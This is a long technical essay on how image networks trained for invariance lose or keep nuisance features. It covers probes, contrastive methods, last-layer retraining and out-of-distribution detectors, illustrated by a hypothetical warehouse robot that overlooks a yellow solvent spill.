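Here $\tilde F(x)_i$ is the probability that the main classifier gives to class $i$, so the first sum is the classifier's ordinary error. The second sum rises as $D$ gets better at predicting the label. The network has to move evidence about the label out of $z_n$ to keep the second sum low, and it has to use that evidence in $z_s$ to keep the first sum low.

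This training was run on digits with a further term that encourages $z_s$ and $z_n$ to be independent. Afterwards, the main classifier's error was 0.38%, and the error of a classifier on $z_n$ had risen from 0.34% to 27.7%. Swapping $z_n$ between images now changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. However, $z_n$ still contained much information about the label, since random guessing among ten digits would give an error of 90%.

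They also tested networks on digits with a planted cue that revealed the class during training. In one version, the cue was a single pixel whose position encoded the class, and the test images lacked it. In the other, the cue was a background texture, and each test digit had a texture chosen at random. Every network made almost no errors in training.

| Network and training | Test error, pixel removed | Test error, textures random |
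|---|---|---|
| ResNet, ordinary | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible, ordinary | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible, independence loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

A theorem explains when the loss should work. Write $\mathcal D$ for the training conditions and $\mathcal A$ for the changed ones. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Training has succeeded completely, so $I_{\mathcal D}(y;z_n)=0$.
- The change doesn't make the nuisance variables more informative: $I_{\mathcal A}(y;z_n) \le I_{\mathcal D}(y;z_n)$.
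- Knowing $z_n$ doesn't make $z_s$ more informative: $I_{\mathcal A}(y;z_s \mid z_n) \le I_{\mathcal A}(y;z_s)$.

Together, the first two give $I_{\mathcal A}(y;z_n)=0$. The chain rule and the third assumption then give $I_{\mathcal A}(y;x) = I_{\mathcal A}(y;z_s\mid z_n) \le I_{\mathcal A}(y;z_s)$. By the data-processing inequality, $z_s$ can't contain more information than $x$, so the two must be equal. After the change, the class scores still hold everything the image reveals about the label. (The paper states the theorem with $I_{\mathcal D}(y;x)$ on one side, but its proof establishes the equality under the changed conditions.)

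The yellow patch violates the second assumption if we treat danger as the label $y$. Before the solvent arrived, yellow had no connection with danger, so the loss did not push the network to move colour from $z_n$ to $z_s$. Afterwards, colour carries about 0.07 bits of information about danger, so the nuisance variables have become more informative. The independence loss can protect a system when a known cue disappears, as in the digit tests, but not when a nuisance becomes a warning. The invertible network still contains the colour, so engineers who hear about the leak could train a new classifier to read it.

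### Robustness to small changes

Engineers often train networks to give the same answer when an input changes slightly. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) showed in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that this can make a network too invariant. In a simple example, a digit classifier first turns every pixel black or white. Small changes in grey then have no effect, so the classifier is very robust, but two images that a person reads as a 1 and a 4 can become identical after this step.

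Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured the effect more fully. For each of 100 handwritten digits, an algorithm found a similar training image of a different digit and copied over the strokes that distinguished it. Successful edits changed an average of about 26 of the 784 pixels. Forty people then labelled the results, and in 55 cases at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. On these images, an ordinary network gave the new label 80% of the time. Five networks designed to be robust gave it only 27% to 58% of the time, although two of them, including the lowest-scoring, were robust to different kinds of change. The 2019 evidence was weaker because the ordinary network tested then scored only 54%, and two of the robust ones did slightly better.

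Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network that was mathematically guaranteed to classify at least 87% of test digits correctly, even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the network's labels matched people's on only 12% of them. The proof was correct, but it relied on the assumption that changes of this size never alter the right answer.

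The conflict is general. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that alters the right answer for an image $x$. Under any simple measure of size, some harmless changes are larger than that. A network robust only up to $\varepsilon^*(x)$ may misclassify images altered in those harmless ways, while one robust beyond it ignores at least one change that matters. A measure that avoided the conflict would place every image closer to all images with the same label than to any with a different one. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone with the measure could label any image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

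A similar mismatch arises with the robot. A slightly brighter lamp changes every pixel, while a small yellow patch changes only a few. If the engineers measure change by its total size over the image and require the robot to be robust to the brighter lamp, they may also be requiring it to be robust to the patch.

These experiments used only digits and tested only the network's final answer. The effect inside the network may be the reverse. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which robust networks rarely gave similar internal scores to images of different classes. Research on *model metamers*, which are inputs generated to match a network's activations, also suggests this. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a 2023 study that generated them for more than a dozen image networks. Metamers that matched the deeper layers looked like noise, and people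 could identify them only at about chance level. Training the networks against adversarial examples improved people's recognition more than anything else did, but it didn't close the gap between people and the networks.

Many of these invariances are specific to one network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that inputs became more recognizable when they had to match several networks at once. One network might therefore still detect a warning signal that another has learned to ignore, although the paper didn't test warning signals.

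### A probe for the yellow patch

Suppose the engineers photograph 1,000 spots on the warehouse floor twice, once with grey tape and once with yellow tape of the same size and shape, so that colour is the only systematic difference. They train a linear probe on the representations from 800 spots and test it on both photographs of the other 200. Keeping the test spots separate stops the probe from scoring well by memorizing places.

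Guessing would be right 50% of the time. To see how much higher a probe could score by luck, the engineers shuffle the colour labels and retrain the probe many times. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) did this 1,000 times for each of its probes. With 400 test images, about 95% of the shuffled probes should score below 54%.

Suppose the real probe scores 71% on both colours. That is far above 54%, so the representation still contains some information about the colour. In 10,000 ordinary scenes, the probe flags 142 of the 200 with yellow and mistakenly flags 2,842 of the others. With the danger probabilities from the solvent example, about 88 of these 2,984 flagged scenes are dangerous, or 3%. The robot stops only when the probability of danger is above 5%, so it still never stops. The flag carries about 0.006 bits of information about danger, compared with 0.07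 bits for the colour itself. The probe would have to be right about 82% of the time on each colour to raise the probability of danger in a flagged scene above 5%. A stricter cut-off for flagging might also help, but the probe would then miss more yellow.

If the probe scored 52% instead, the model might have discarded the colour, or the probe might be too simple to detect it. The engineers might also have averaged the representation over the whole image, which can hide a small patch. They should try more data, separate probes for different parts of the image, and a small neural network as the probe. If none of these detects the colour and a search finds yellow and grey floors with matching representations, the model has probably discarded it.

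A more powerful probe may learn the task instead of revealing what the representation makes available. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) therefore recommends comparing a probe's score with its score on control tasks, such as predicting arbitrary labels. It also cautions against subtracting one layer's probe score from another's to measure lost information. If a probe scores 95% at an early layer and 71% at a later one, the network hasn't necessarily lost information about the colour, because the later layer may store it in a form that is harder to read. Probing can also show how well an OOD detector built on a given set of features could perform.

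### What models from 2025 and 2026 keep

Recent measurements on vision-language models, which answer questions about images, mostly find information that the models encode but don't use. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked two such models about the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. When a model answered wrongly, they used a probe to check whether the right answer could be recovered from the model's representation of the image. It could be recovered in 84.4% of errors for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 70.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

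They also calculated how far an imperfect probe could have inflated these figures. Let $M=1$ if the probe finds the evidence and $M=0$ if it doesn't, and let $M_-$ be its result after they add noise to the object. Then the share of errors with unused evidence is at least

$$1 - \frac{P(M=0 \mid \text{error})}{P(M_-=0 \mid \text{error})}.$$

The formula assumes that the probe fails to detect the evidence at least as often when the evidence is absent as when noise obscures it. The lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. An intervention that directed the model's attention to the object supported the diagnosis, correcting 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found the evidence, compared with 12% of the others.

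*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a similar pattern in three models on twelve benchmarks. Probes could detect evidence for the right answer in intermediate layers, but that evidence had little effect on the output until the last layers. Many answers also stayed the same, and still counted as correct, as the researchers blurred the image further.

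These results are encouraging, because an unused signal is easier to recover than a removed one. But LLaVA and Qwen are small compared with the best models of late 2026, and nobody had trained them to ignore colour. A robot trained to ignore colour may have lost much more of this information.

Training strongly affects what information probes can recover from image encoders, the networks that produce representations for other systems to use. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders for traces of image processing and camera type. From some encoders trained on captioned images, a linear probe could identify the compression setting, sharpening or resizing more than 80% of the time. To test for the camera's manufacturer, the researchers masked 95% of each photograph so that the probe couldn't guess it from the subject.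 With the encoders trained on captions, probes still identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When the researchers trained one such model with random colour changes, greyscale and blur, probes recovered far less about processing and usually less about the camera.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, looked for the cause by training networks on images whose compression settings matched their class to varying degrees. When the setting was unrelated to the class, a probe could identify it only slightly better than by guessing. As the link grew stronger, the probe became more accurate, and it also got better at identifying resizing and the make of camera. Suppressing one trace likewise weakened others that the researchers hadn't targeted. If the warehouse engineers remove floor colour, their model could therefore lose other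 information they meant to keep.

Some of these traces, which were a nuisance for recognizing objects, now help to detect AI-generated images. Stojnić and colleagues found that sensitivity to them partly explains why certain encoders are good at this. An encoder trained to ignore the traces might well miss more fakes.

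## Keeping information the task does not need

The route planner can ignore floor colour while the robot keeps that information for other uses. Engineers can train the network to keep such features for a later spill detector, or reuse a network that happens to have kept them. In both cases the stored colour information may mislead the planner again, which invariance was meant to prevent.

### What colour changes remove

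Contrastive learning is a common way to train an image network without labels. Engineers make two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring it. They train the network to represent the two copies similarly and to represent copies of other images differently. This pushes the network to ignore whatever the alterations change.

In *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2021) measured the loss of information. They trained one network on changes of position, such as crops and mirror flips, and another on changes of appearance, such as colour shifts and blur. They then tried to predict facts about computer-generated scenes from each network's representation. The scores below are $R^2$, the share of the variation that the predictions explain.

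| Predicted fact | Position changes | Appearance changes | Both representations joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight colour | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Object colour | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Background colour | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Object rotation (one axis) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Training on appearance changes removed most of the information about the spotlight's colour but little of the information about the background's colour. The effects also spread to changes that the training didn't include, such as sharpening. In photographs of real objects, the network trained on crops and flips was even less sensitive to a moving spotlight than the one trained on colour shifts. The alterations used in training are therefore only a rough guide to what a network ignores.

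Joining the two representations end to end restored almost everything, but the robot would have to run two networks on every image.

### A separate space for each change

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, aimed for similar protection with a single network. Their method, leave-one-out contrastive learning, adds several small output networks, or heads, that each map the network's shared representation into a separate space. One space should ignore every alteration, and each of the others should stay sensitive to exactly one.

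Take rotation and colour as the alterations. The method makes a reference copy of an image, say turned by 90 degrees and tinted red, and three more copies:

- Copy 0 has its own random rotation and its own random tint.
- Copy 1 has the reference's rotation and a random tint.
- Copy 2 has the reference's tint and a random rotation.

In the all-invariant space, the reference should lie close to copy 0. In the rotation space, it should lie close to copy 1 and far from copies 0 and 2. In the colour space, it should lie close to copy 2 and far from copies 0 and 1. Copies of other images should lie far from the reference in every space.

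Let $s_{i,j}$ be a positive number that grows with the similarity between the reference and copy $j$ in space $i$, and let $N_i$ be the sum of the same quantity over other images. With $n$ alterations, the loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{n+1}\left[\log\frac{s_{0,0}}{s_{0,0}+N_0}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{s_{i,i}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n}s_{i,j}+N_i}\right].$$

The first term is ordinary contrastive learning. In the other terms, the denominator includes copies of the same image with a different rotation or tint, so the network has to tell these apart to reduce the loss. It can do that only if the shared layers keep information about rotation and tint.

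Xiao and colleagues tested this with two probes. One predicted which of four rotations an image had, and the other predicted which of 100 kinds of object it showed. Random guessing would get 25% of the rotations right.

| Training | Rotation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, without rotation changes | 61.1% | 81.0% |
| Contrastive, with rotation changes | 43.3% | 79.4% |
| Leave-one-out, with rotation changes | 65.2% | 80.2% |

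Adding rotation to ordinary contrastive training lowered the rotation probe score by 18 points and did not improve the object score. Rotating both copies by the same angle, a simpler remedy, brought the rotation score back only to 45.5% and lowered the object score to 78.1%. The leave-one-out network told rotations apart better than the network that had never trained on them, and its object score fell by less than a point.

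The method also helped on tasks where colour or orientation matters. The flower test below gave the classifier ten labelled pictures of each kind.

| Training | 1,010 species | 200 birds | 102 flowers | 100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, colour changes | 36.2% | 36.7% | 77.3% | 81.0% |
| Leave-one-out, colour changes | 41.2% | 40.1% | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Leave-one-out, colour and rotation | 44.0% | 39.6% | 80.8% | 79.2% |
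| The same, with all spaces joined | 46.1% | 39.3% | 78.8% | 81.2% |

Part of the gain from joining the spaces comes from having more heads. Xiao and colleagues also gave ordinary contrastive training extra heads and trained both methods on colour, rotation and texture changes. The gap in species accuracy then shrank to 2.5 points, with ordinary training at 43.4% and the joined spaces at 45.9%.

### When a classifier leans on what was kept

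Storing a nuisance feature makes it available to every later classifier, including those that shouldn't use it. Xiao and colleagues' own results support this objection. They trained classifiers on clean photographs using different combinations of spaces, then tested them on photographs with noise, blur and similar damage.

| Spaces the classifier could use | Clean photographs | Damaged photographs |
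|---|---|---|
| All-invariant only | 78.5% | 48.0% |
| With the colour space | 79.7% | 47.1% |
| With the rotation space | 81.5% | 52.6% |
| With the texture space | 80.3% | 44.1% |
| With all three | 82.2% | 48.0% |

Texture is a strong cue in clean photographs, so the classifier relied on it and did worse once damage changed the texture. But the rotation space raised both scores, so extra information doesn't always do harm.

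Separate spaces at least let engineers choose which information each component receives. They could connect the route planner only to the all-invariant space and a spill detector to the colour space. In the table, the equivalent choice for texture lowers the score by about two points on clean photographs and raises it by about four on damaged ones. Xiao and colleagues didn't test such a split with a danger signal. The split works only if the planner can't get colour information any other way, so engineers couldn't train the planner and the shared layers together without further checks.

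### What ordinary training already keeps

Engineers may not need a special method if ordinary training has kept the feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, looked for unused information in networks that had learned misleading cues. One test used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto photographs of land or water. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird's usual habitat.

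An ordinary network averaged 98.1% accuracy, but only 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The researchers then replaced its last layer and trained only the new one, on a small set with equal numbers of each combination. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9%, while the average fell to 94.2%. Unlike the independence loss, this method leaves the representation as it was and changes only how the network uses it.

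A network trained only on images with the expected background still learned to recognize the bird. It scored 38.4% on its worst combination of bird and background, but 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The results were similar when they trained networks to recognize the background instead of the bird.

In a harsher test, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a car or truck in its bottom half, and the digit always predicted the vehicle in training. A new last layer could not reliably recover the vehicle afterwards, though it could when the digit predicted the vehicle in only 99% of the training images. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. Training the new classifier on features from all layers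 improved accuracy on the worst-performing groups in several standard tests.

*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) helps explain these results with a theoretical analysis of a two-layer network trained on artificial data with one stable feature and one unstable one. Ordinary training learns both, and learns the unstable one faster if it agrees with the label more often. IRMv1, the practical version of invariant risk minimization, learns no new features, so it can only select from those that ordinary training has already found. Chen and colleagues therefore propose a preparatory stage that repeatedly identifies the examples the network gets wrong and trains it on them, while continuing to train it on the ones it gets right.

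These results don't quite cover the yellow patch, because yellow tape gave no information about the robot's route. The proof assumes that each feature agrees with the label more than half the time, and in Waterbirds both the bird and the background helped to predict the answer. A network could therefore keep every cue that once helped with the route and still be poor at detecting yellow. The closest evidence is Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with features that varied at random, in which training weakened the unneeded features but left them partly readable.

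### Using a reliable cue to interpret an unreliable one

Keeping an unstable feature helps only if the system can work out what the feature means in the current environment. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) shows when a system can do this without new labels. Its method, Stable Feature Boosting, uses predictions from stable features to learn how to use the unstable ones.

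Suppose the robot has a gas sensor, and the engineers have already established how its readings relate to danger in any warehouse. Colour is the unstable feature. After the solvent arrives, the method would work like this:

1. For each scene, it uses the gas reading to estimate the probability of danger, and draws a provisional label with that probability.
2. It trains a classifier to predict the provisional labels from colour alone.
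3. It corrects this classifier for the errors in the provisional labels.
4. It combines the corrected estimate from colour with the estimate from gas.

Write $D$ for the true danger and $\hat D$ for the provisional label. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the share of dangerous scenes that get the label "danger", and $\epsilon_0$ the share of safe scenes that get the label "safe". The correction is

$$P(D=1\mid \text{colour})=\frac{P(\hat D=1\mid \text{colour})+\epsilon_0-1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1}.$$

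Suppose the sensor's provisional labels catch only half of the dangerous scenes, so $\epsilon_1=0.5$, and are right about 99.3% of the safe ones. In scenes with yellow, 30.3% of the provisional labels will be "danger". The robot can still use the formula to learn the true probability of danger given yellow in the solvent example, which is $(0.303+0.993-1)/(0.993+0.5-1)\approx 0.60$.

To combine the two estimates, the method adds their log-odds and subtracts the log-odds of danger overall, which would otherwise count twice.

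The guarantee has three conditions. The link between gas and danger must be the same as before, the gas reading must be informative in the new warehouse, and gas and colour must be independent once we know whether the scene is dangerous. The last condition would fail if big leaks produced both more gas and a stronger yellow. If the sensor is weak, the denominator is close to zero and small errors in the estimates become large ones.

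On a version of Colored MNIST, accuracy rose from 70.6% with stable features alone to 88.1% after the method learned to use colour. A model trained on labelled test data reached 89.9%. In an artificial problem that broke the independence condition, accuracy still rose from 74.9% to 88.6%, so the condition may be stricter than necessary. Gains on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches were smaller, at two to three points. On a collection of medical images, all the methods did about equally well after proper tuning.

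This approach partly answers the objection about stored features, because it relearns the role of colour in each new place instead of reusing an old one. But it can learn that yellow signals danger only if another cue already identifies some of the spills. The original robot had no danger labels and no sensor to provide such a cue, so it had nothing to learn the link from.

### Large pretrained models

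Many developers now take a large encoder that someone else trained on a broad collection of images, freeze it, and train a small classifier on top. The encoder may have kept many features that the classifier's task does not need. In pathology, for example, encoders analyse images of tissue. Laboratories stain tissue differently and use different scanners, and the images carry traces of both.

de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten encoders on tissue from five medical centres. From the representation of one of them, Phikon-v2, a simple classifier identified the centre 99.3% of the time and the type of cancer 83% of the time. When a method that compares each image with its nearest neighbours got the cancer wrong, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre. If the centre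 had no influence, about 20% would have.

*HERO* (2026) warns that every model built on such an encoder inherits the scanner and stain information. Ordinary photographs have the same problem. Ramos and colleagues tested whether encoders could find a second photograph of the same object, taken with a different type of camera. An encoder that was almost perfect at this could fall below 85% when the wrong answers were taken with the same type of camera as the first photograph.

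Correcting the data afterwards may not be enough. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a study of 20 pathology encoders in which standardizing the stain colours and adjusting the representations did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres.

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, instead retrained ten encoders to ignore scanner and stain. The encoders' average score on a robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and their results on medical tasks also improved. Before retraining, Phikon-v2 grouped lymph node images from five medical centres by centre. Afterwards it grouped them by whether they contained cancer, even though none of the five centres had been in the retraining data.

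This is strong evidence against keeping scanner traces for diagnosis, but much weaker evidence that the traces are worthless, because the tasks were all biological, such as grading tumours or predicting survival. If a scanner slowly went out of adjustment, or a laboratory received a bad batch of stain, those traces could be the first sign that the diagnoses were becoming unreliable. Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off, but they didn't measure whether losing the traces makes such faults harder to detect.

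The dataset can hide the problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that in the main public collection, each site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A model can therefore get the disease right by recognizing where the slide came from. Removing misleading cues can reduce accuracy outside pathology too. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, extra training against such cues lowered the vision-language models' overall performance.

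An encoder described as "broad" may still have discarded colour. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge* (2026) gives a short proof that the training loss of DINO, a widely used method for training encoders without labels, is lowest when the network's output stays the same under changes of colour, contrast and style. The proof concerns the final output, so earlier layers may still contain the colour, and engineers should probe those too.

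Newer training methods use this difference between layers. *Soft Equivariance Regularization for Invariant Self-Supervised Learning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains the last layer for invariance and an earlier layer for equivariance, meaning that its features change in step with the image. If the image turns by 90 degrees, the earlier layer's grid of features should turn too. This added 0.8% to the training computation and raised accuracy on ImageNet by 0.84 points. Training for equivariance closer to the output lowered accuracy, so storing the information earlier in the network seems to help.

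Their method covers rotations, flips and changes of scale. It doesn't protect colour, and may make the earlier layer less sensitive to it, because training still recolours the copies at random. For geometry, even plain augmentation can preserve information. *SEIS* (2026) compared networks trained with and without geometric changes. Training with them raised the invariance score in the deepest layer from about 0.28 to 0.41, and a score for preserved geometric information from about 0.45 to 0.62. Rotation had the opposite effect in ordinary contrastive training, so engineers have to measure the effect on their own network.

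### Choosing where to keep it

The warehouse engineers could also save the camera images themselves. The entries for such a log are inferred from how the log works, not from experiments.

| Option | What it preserves | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate spaces | The kinds of change that engineers chose before training | Retraining the network, and a larger representation if they join the spaces | Misses features nobody chose; a classifier with access may rely on the wrong space |
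| Frozen broad encoder | Whatever its original training happened to keep | Little training, but another network to run | May have lost the feature already; passes misleading cues to every model built on it |
| Log of raw images | Nearly everything the camera recorded | Storage, security and workers' privacy | Doesn't warn anyone until somebody analyses it |

Separate spaces give engineers the most control if they can name the feature in advance. They would naturally choose the robot's colour changes, but probably nobody would think of a warning that depends on the shape of a shadow. A broad encoder covers more features, but engineers don't choose which ones. The yellow-tape probe from the earlier audit would show whether the encoder detects small patches of colour, and a second encoder with different training could capture some of the features the first one misses.

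If the engineers guessed wrong, they can use the log to correct the mistake, but only after workers report the leak. They can then label the spills in the saved images and train a new network from the pixels. Ten images a second at 100 kilobytes each take up 3.6 gigabytes an hour, so a company would probably keep everything for a few weeks and only a sample after that. It should choose the sample partly at random. If it saves only the scenes that the robot's own network flags as unusual, it may lose the yellow ones when that network is colour-blind.

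No combination of these methods is guaranteed to keep every cue that may matter later, because the networks have limited capacity and even the log contains only what the camera could capture. If the next solvent is colourless, the engineers will need another kind of sensor.

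## Building a detector for unfamiliar inputs

Information that a robot retains but doesn't currently use can prevent harm only if some component checks it. For unforeseen dangers, the usual choice is an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which needs no examples of the danger. But most OOD detectors rely on the task network's representation, so they miss what that representation leaves out.

### Scoring an input

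Let $z=E(x)$ be the representation of an input $x$ in the layer just before the network's output. From it the network computes a score for each possible answer $k$, called a logit, as a weighted sum $\ell_k = w_k^\top z$. For the robot, the answers could be "left", "right" and "straight on". The *maximum logit* score is the highest of these sums:

$$s(x)=\max_k\, w_k^\top z.$$

If the highest logit is low, the network found little evidence for any answer, and the detector raises an alarm. An older method converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 and uses the highest probability. That conversion depends only on the differences between logits, so it loses their absolute size. Logits of 10, 2 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 1, −7 and −7, although a top logit of 1 reflects much less evidence than a top logit of 10.

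The Mahalanobis distance instead compares the representation with those of the training data. For each answer $k$, engineers compute the average training representation $\mu_k$. They also compute a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the training representations vary around these averages, and in which directions. The score is the distance to the nearest average:

$$d(x)=\min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k).$$

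Here a high score triggers the alarm. The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training data varied little. Suppose one number in the robot's representation tracks its position in the lane, with a standard deviation of 2, and an unrelated number tracks floor colour, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A deviation of 0.4 in the position number adds 0.04 to the score, while the same deviation in the colour number adds 16. In principle, this score suits ignored features better than the maximum logit, which gives weight to a feature only if it helps to choose an answer.

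A generative model learns what the training inputs look like. A detector can use the model to estimate an input's probability density $p(x)$ and flag the input if the density is low. It can also cover parts of an image, have the model fill them in, and measure how far the result differs from the original.

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

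### Missing familiar features

The maximum logit works surprisingly well for such a simple score. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) trained image classifiers on some classes in a dataset and tested whether detectors could recognize images from other classes as new.

| Image collection | Known and new classes | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 and 4 | 0.883 | 0.597 |
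| CIFAR-100 | 10 and 10 | 0.757 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette | 6 and 4 | 0.814 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easier new classes | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.818 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, harder new classes | 1,000 and 1,000 | 0.732 | 0.515 |

According to the familiarity hypothesis, the maximum logit mainly detects the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A classifier learns features that respond to parts of the objects it knows, such as wheels or ears. A new object activates fewer of these features, so every logit stays low. On CIFAR-10, images of known classes activated about ten features above a threshold, compared with about six for images of new classes.

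To check that the missing features belong to the object and not the background, the researchers trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, such as dogs and trains, and held back seven others, such as cats and buses. Then, in images where the object's outline had been traced, they blurred the object and left the background sharp. If a feature's activation changed, it had to depend at least partly on the object. Some activations fell when the object was blurred, and others rose.

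Dietterich and Guyer examined 857 images of the held-back objects and calculated how much each type of feature lowered the top logit. In the image with the strongest novelty signal, features that normally respond to the object and count in favour of the answer lowered the logit by 6.2. Features that respond to the object's absence and count against the answer lowered it by another 1.1, and the remaining types together lowered it by less than 0.2. Across all the images, the familiar object features accounted for almost all the variation in the novelty score.

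The hypothesis implies that hiding a known object makes it look new. When the researchers blurred the known objects, the AUROC for telling them from new ones fell from 0.67 to 0.54. A dirty lens, or a pallet blocking half the view, could therefore set off the same alarm in a warehouse robot as an object it has never seen.

It also implies that a detector should improve if its network learns more features. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on ten classes from CIFAR-100 and another on the same ten plus 80 auxiliary classes. The detector used only the logits of the original ten classes in both cases, but its AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.886. Many features in the second network were more specialized, and a few were active on fewer than 2% of images. This suggests labelling ladders, hoses and puddles in the warehouse training images even if the route doesn't depend on them, although nobody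 has tested this on a danger signal.

New objects still produced weaker activations than known ones after the auxiliary training. Dietterich and Guyer compare this to a 1970 experiment by Blakemore and Cooper, who raised kittens among only vertical or only horizontal lines. The kittens became almost blind to lines in the other direction. A network may similarly be limited to the kinds of variation in its training data.

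### A fairer test of distances

The poor Mahalanobis results don't show that distance-based detectors fail in general. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that part of the problem is the length of the representation, meaning the overall size of its numbers. The method assumes that the representations of each class follow a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread, but in many networks their length varies far more than this allows. An image with a short representation then gets a low distance and is treated as familiar, whatever it shows.

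One remedy is to scale every representation to length 1 before computing the distance. This consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet networks. On the NINCO test, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the best normalized detector missed 18.4% of the unfamiliar ones. Without normalization, one strong network missed 58.2% and a slightly less accurate one missed 31.3%, so a network's accuracy on its task is a poor guide to how well it can be used to detect unfamiliar images.

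Müller and Hein also explain why distance-based detectors often accept plain black or single-colour images as familiar. Such images contain little variation, so they activate few features and produce short representations. The same weak activations should give low logits, which would set off the maximum-logit alarm. If a spill filled the robot's view with uniform yellow, the two detectors might disagree, so an engineer could run both.

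Combining detectors doesn't reliably help. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) added a Mahalanobis score to a score based on the highest probability. The sum outperformed both scores for some networks on texture images, but had no clear advantage on two other collections.

The best choice of detector also depends on the network and on how unusual the input is. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) used eight measurements of how a classifier arranges its training data to predict which detectors would do well. They developed the predictor on one network design and applied it to another. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, the predictor's shortlist of detectors reduced the average shortfall from the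 best possible choice by 55% to 80%. The predictor needed no unfamiliar images for the new network, which is useful when the danger is still unknown.

Keeping only the directions in which the training representations vary most also improved many detectors. In the warehouse, however, this filter could discard the direction that records yellow patches. The patches are small and rare, so colour may account for very little of the total variation.

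### A new object beside a familiar one

Dietterich and Guyer predict that familiarity-based detectors will miss a new object when it appears beside a familiar one, because the familiar object activates the usual features and keeps the top logit high. They did not test this, but it follows from how the score works.

A warehouse image almost always contains familiar things. Suppose lane markings add 4 to the robot's logit for "straight on", shelves add 3 and the open aisle adds 2, for a total of 9. The detector's alarm goes off when the total is below 5. If a wet yellow patch covers part of the lane markings, their contribution falls to 3.5 and the total falls to 8.5, so the alarm doesn't go off. The yellow contributes nothing because colour never helped to choose a route, so violet foam in the same place would have the same effect.

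Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects in an image first and then scoring each one separately. Spills are difficult for this method because they have no fixed shape, and an object finder that wasn't trained on them may not outline them. They also propose training a network to find anything that looks interesting, then raising an alarm if such a region activates too few known features. Engineers could instead divide the floor into tiles and compare each tile with tiles from the training images. This would keep the shelves from hiding the spill, but each extra tile adds another chance of a false alarm.

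Things that appeared in the background during training may also be harder to detect as unfamiliar. In *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained networks on 745 bird species and tested them on species increasingly distant from those birds in the biological classification. New species in the same genus as a known one were the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.68 for the maximum logit. Detection generally became easier with distance, but plants and fungi were harder to detect than animals that weren't birds. For plants, this may be because they had often appeared behind the birds in training, though the researchers didn't confirm it.

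Yellow tape was also part of the background in the robot's training data. A detector might accept a spill as familiar because it resembles the tape, even if the wet surface is new. Lang and colleagues call a related problem the "familiarity trap", in which a network confidently mistakes a new category for a similar known one. They give the example of mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one, which could be fatal.

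### What a detector cannot separate

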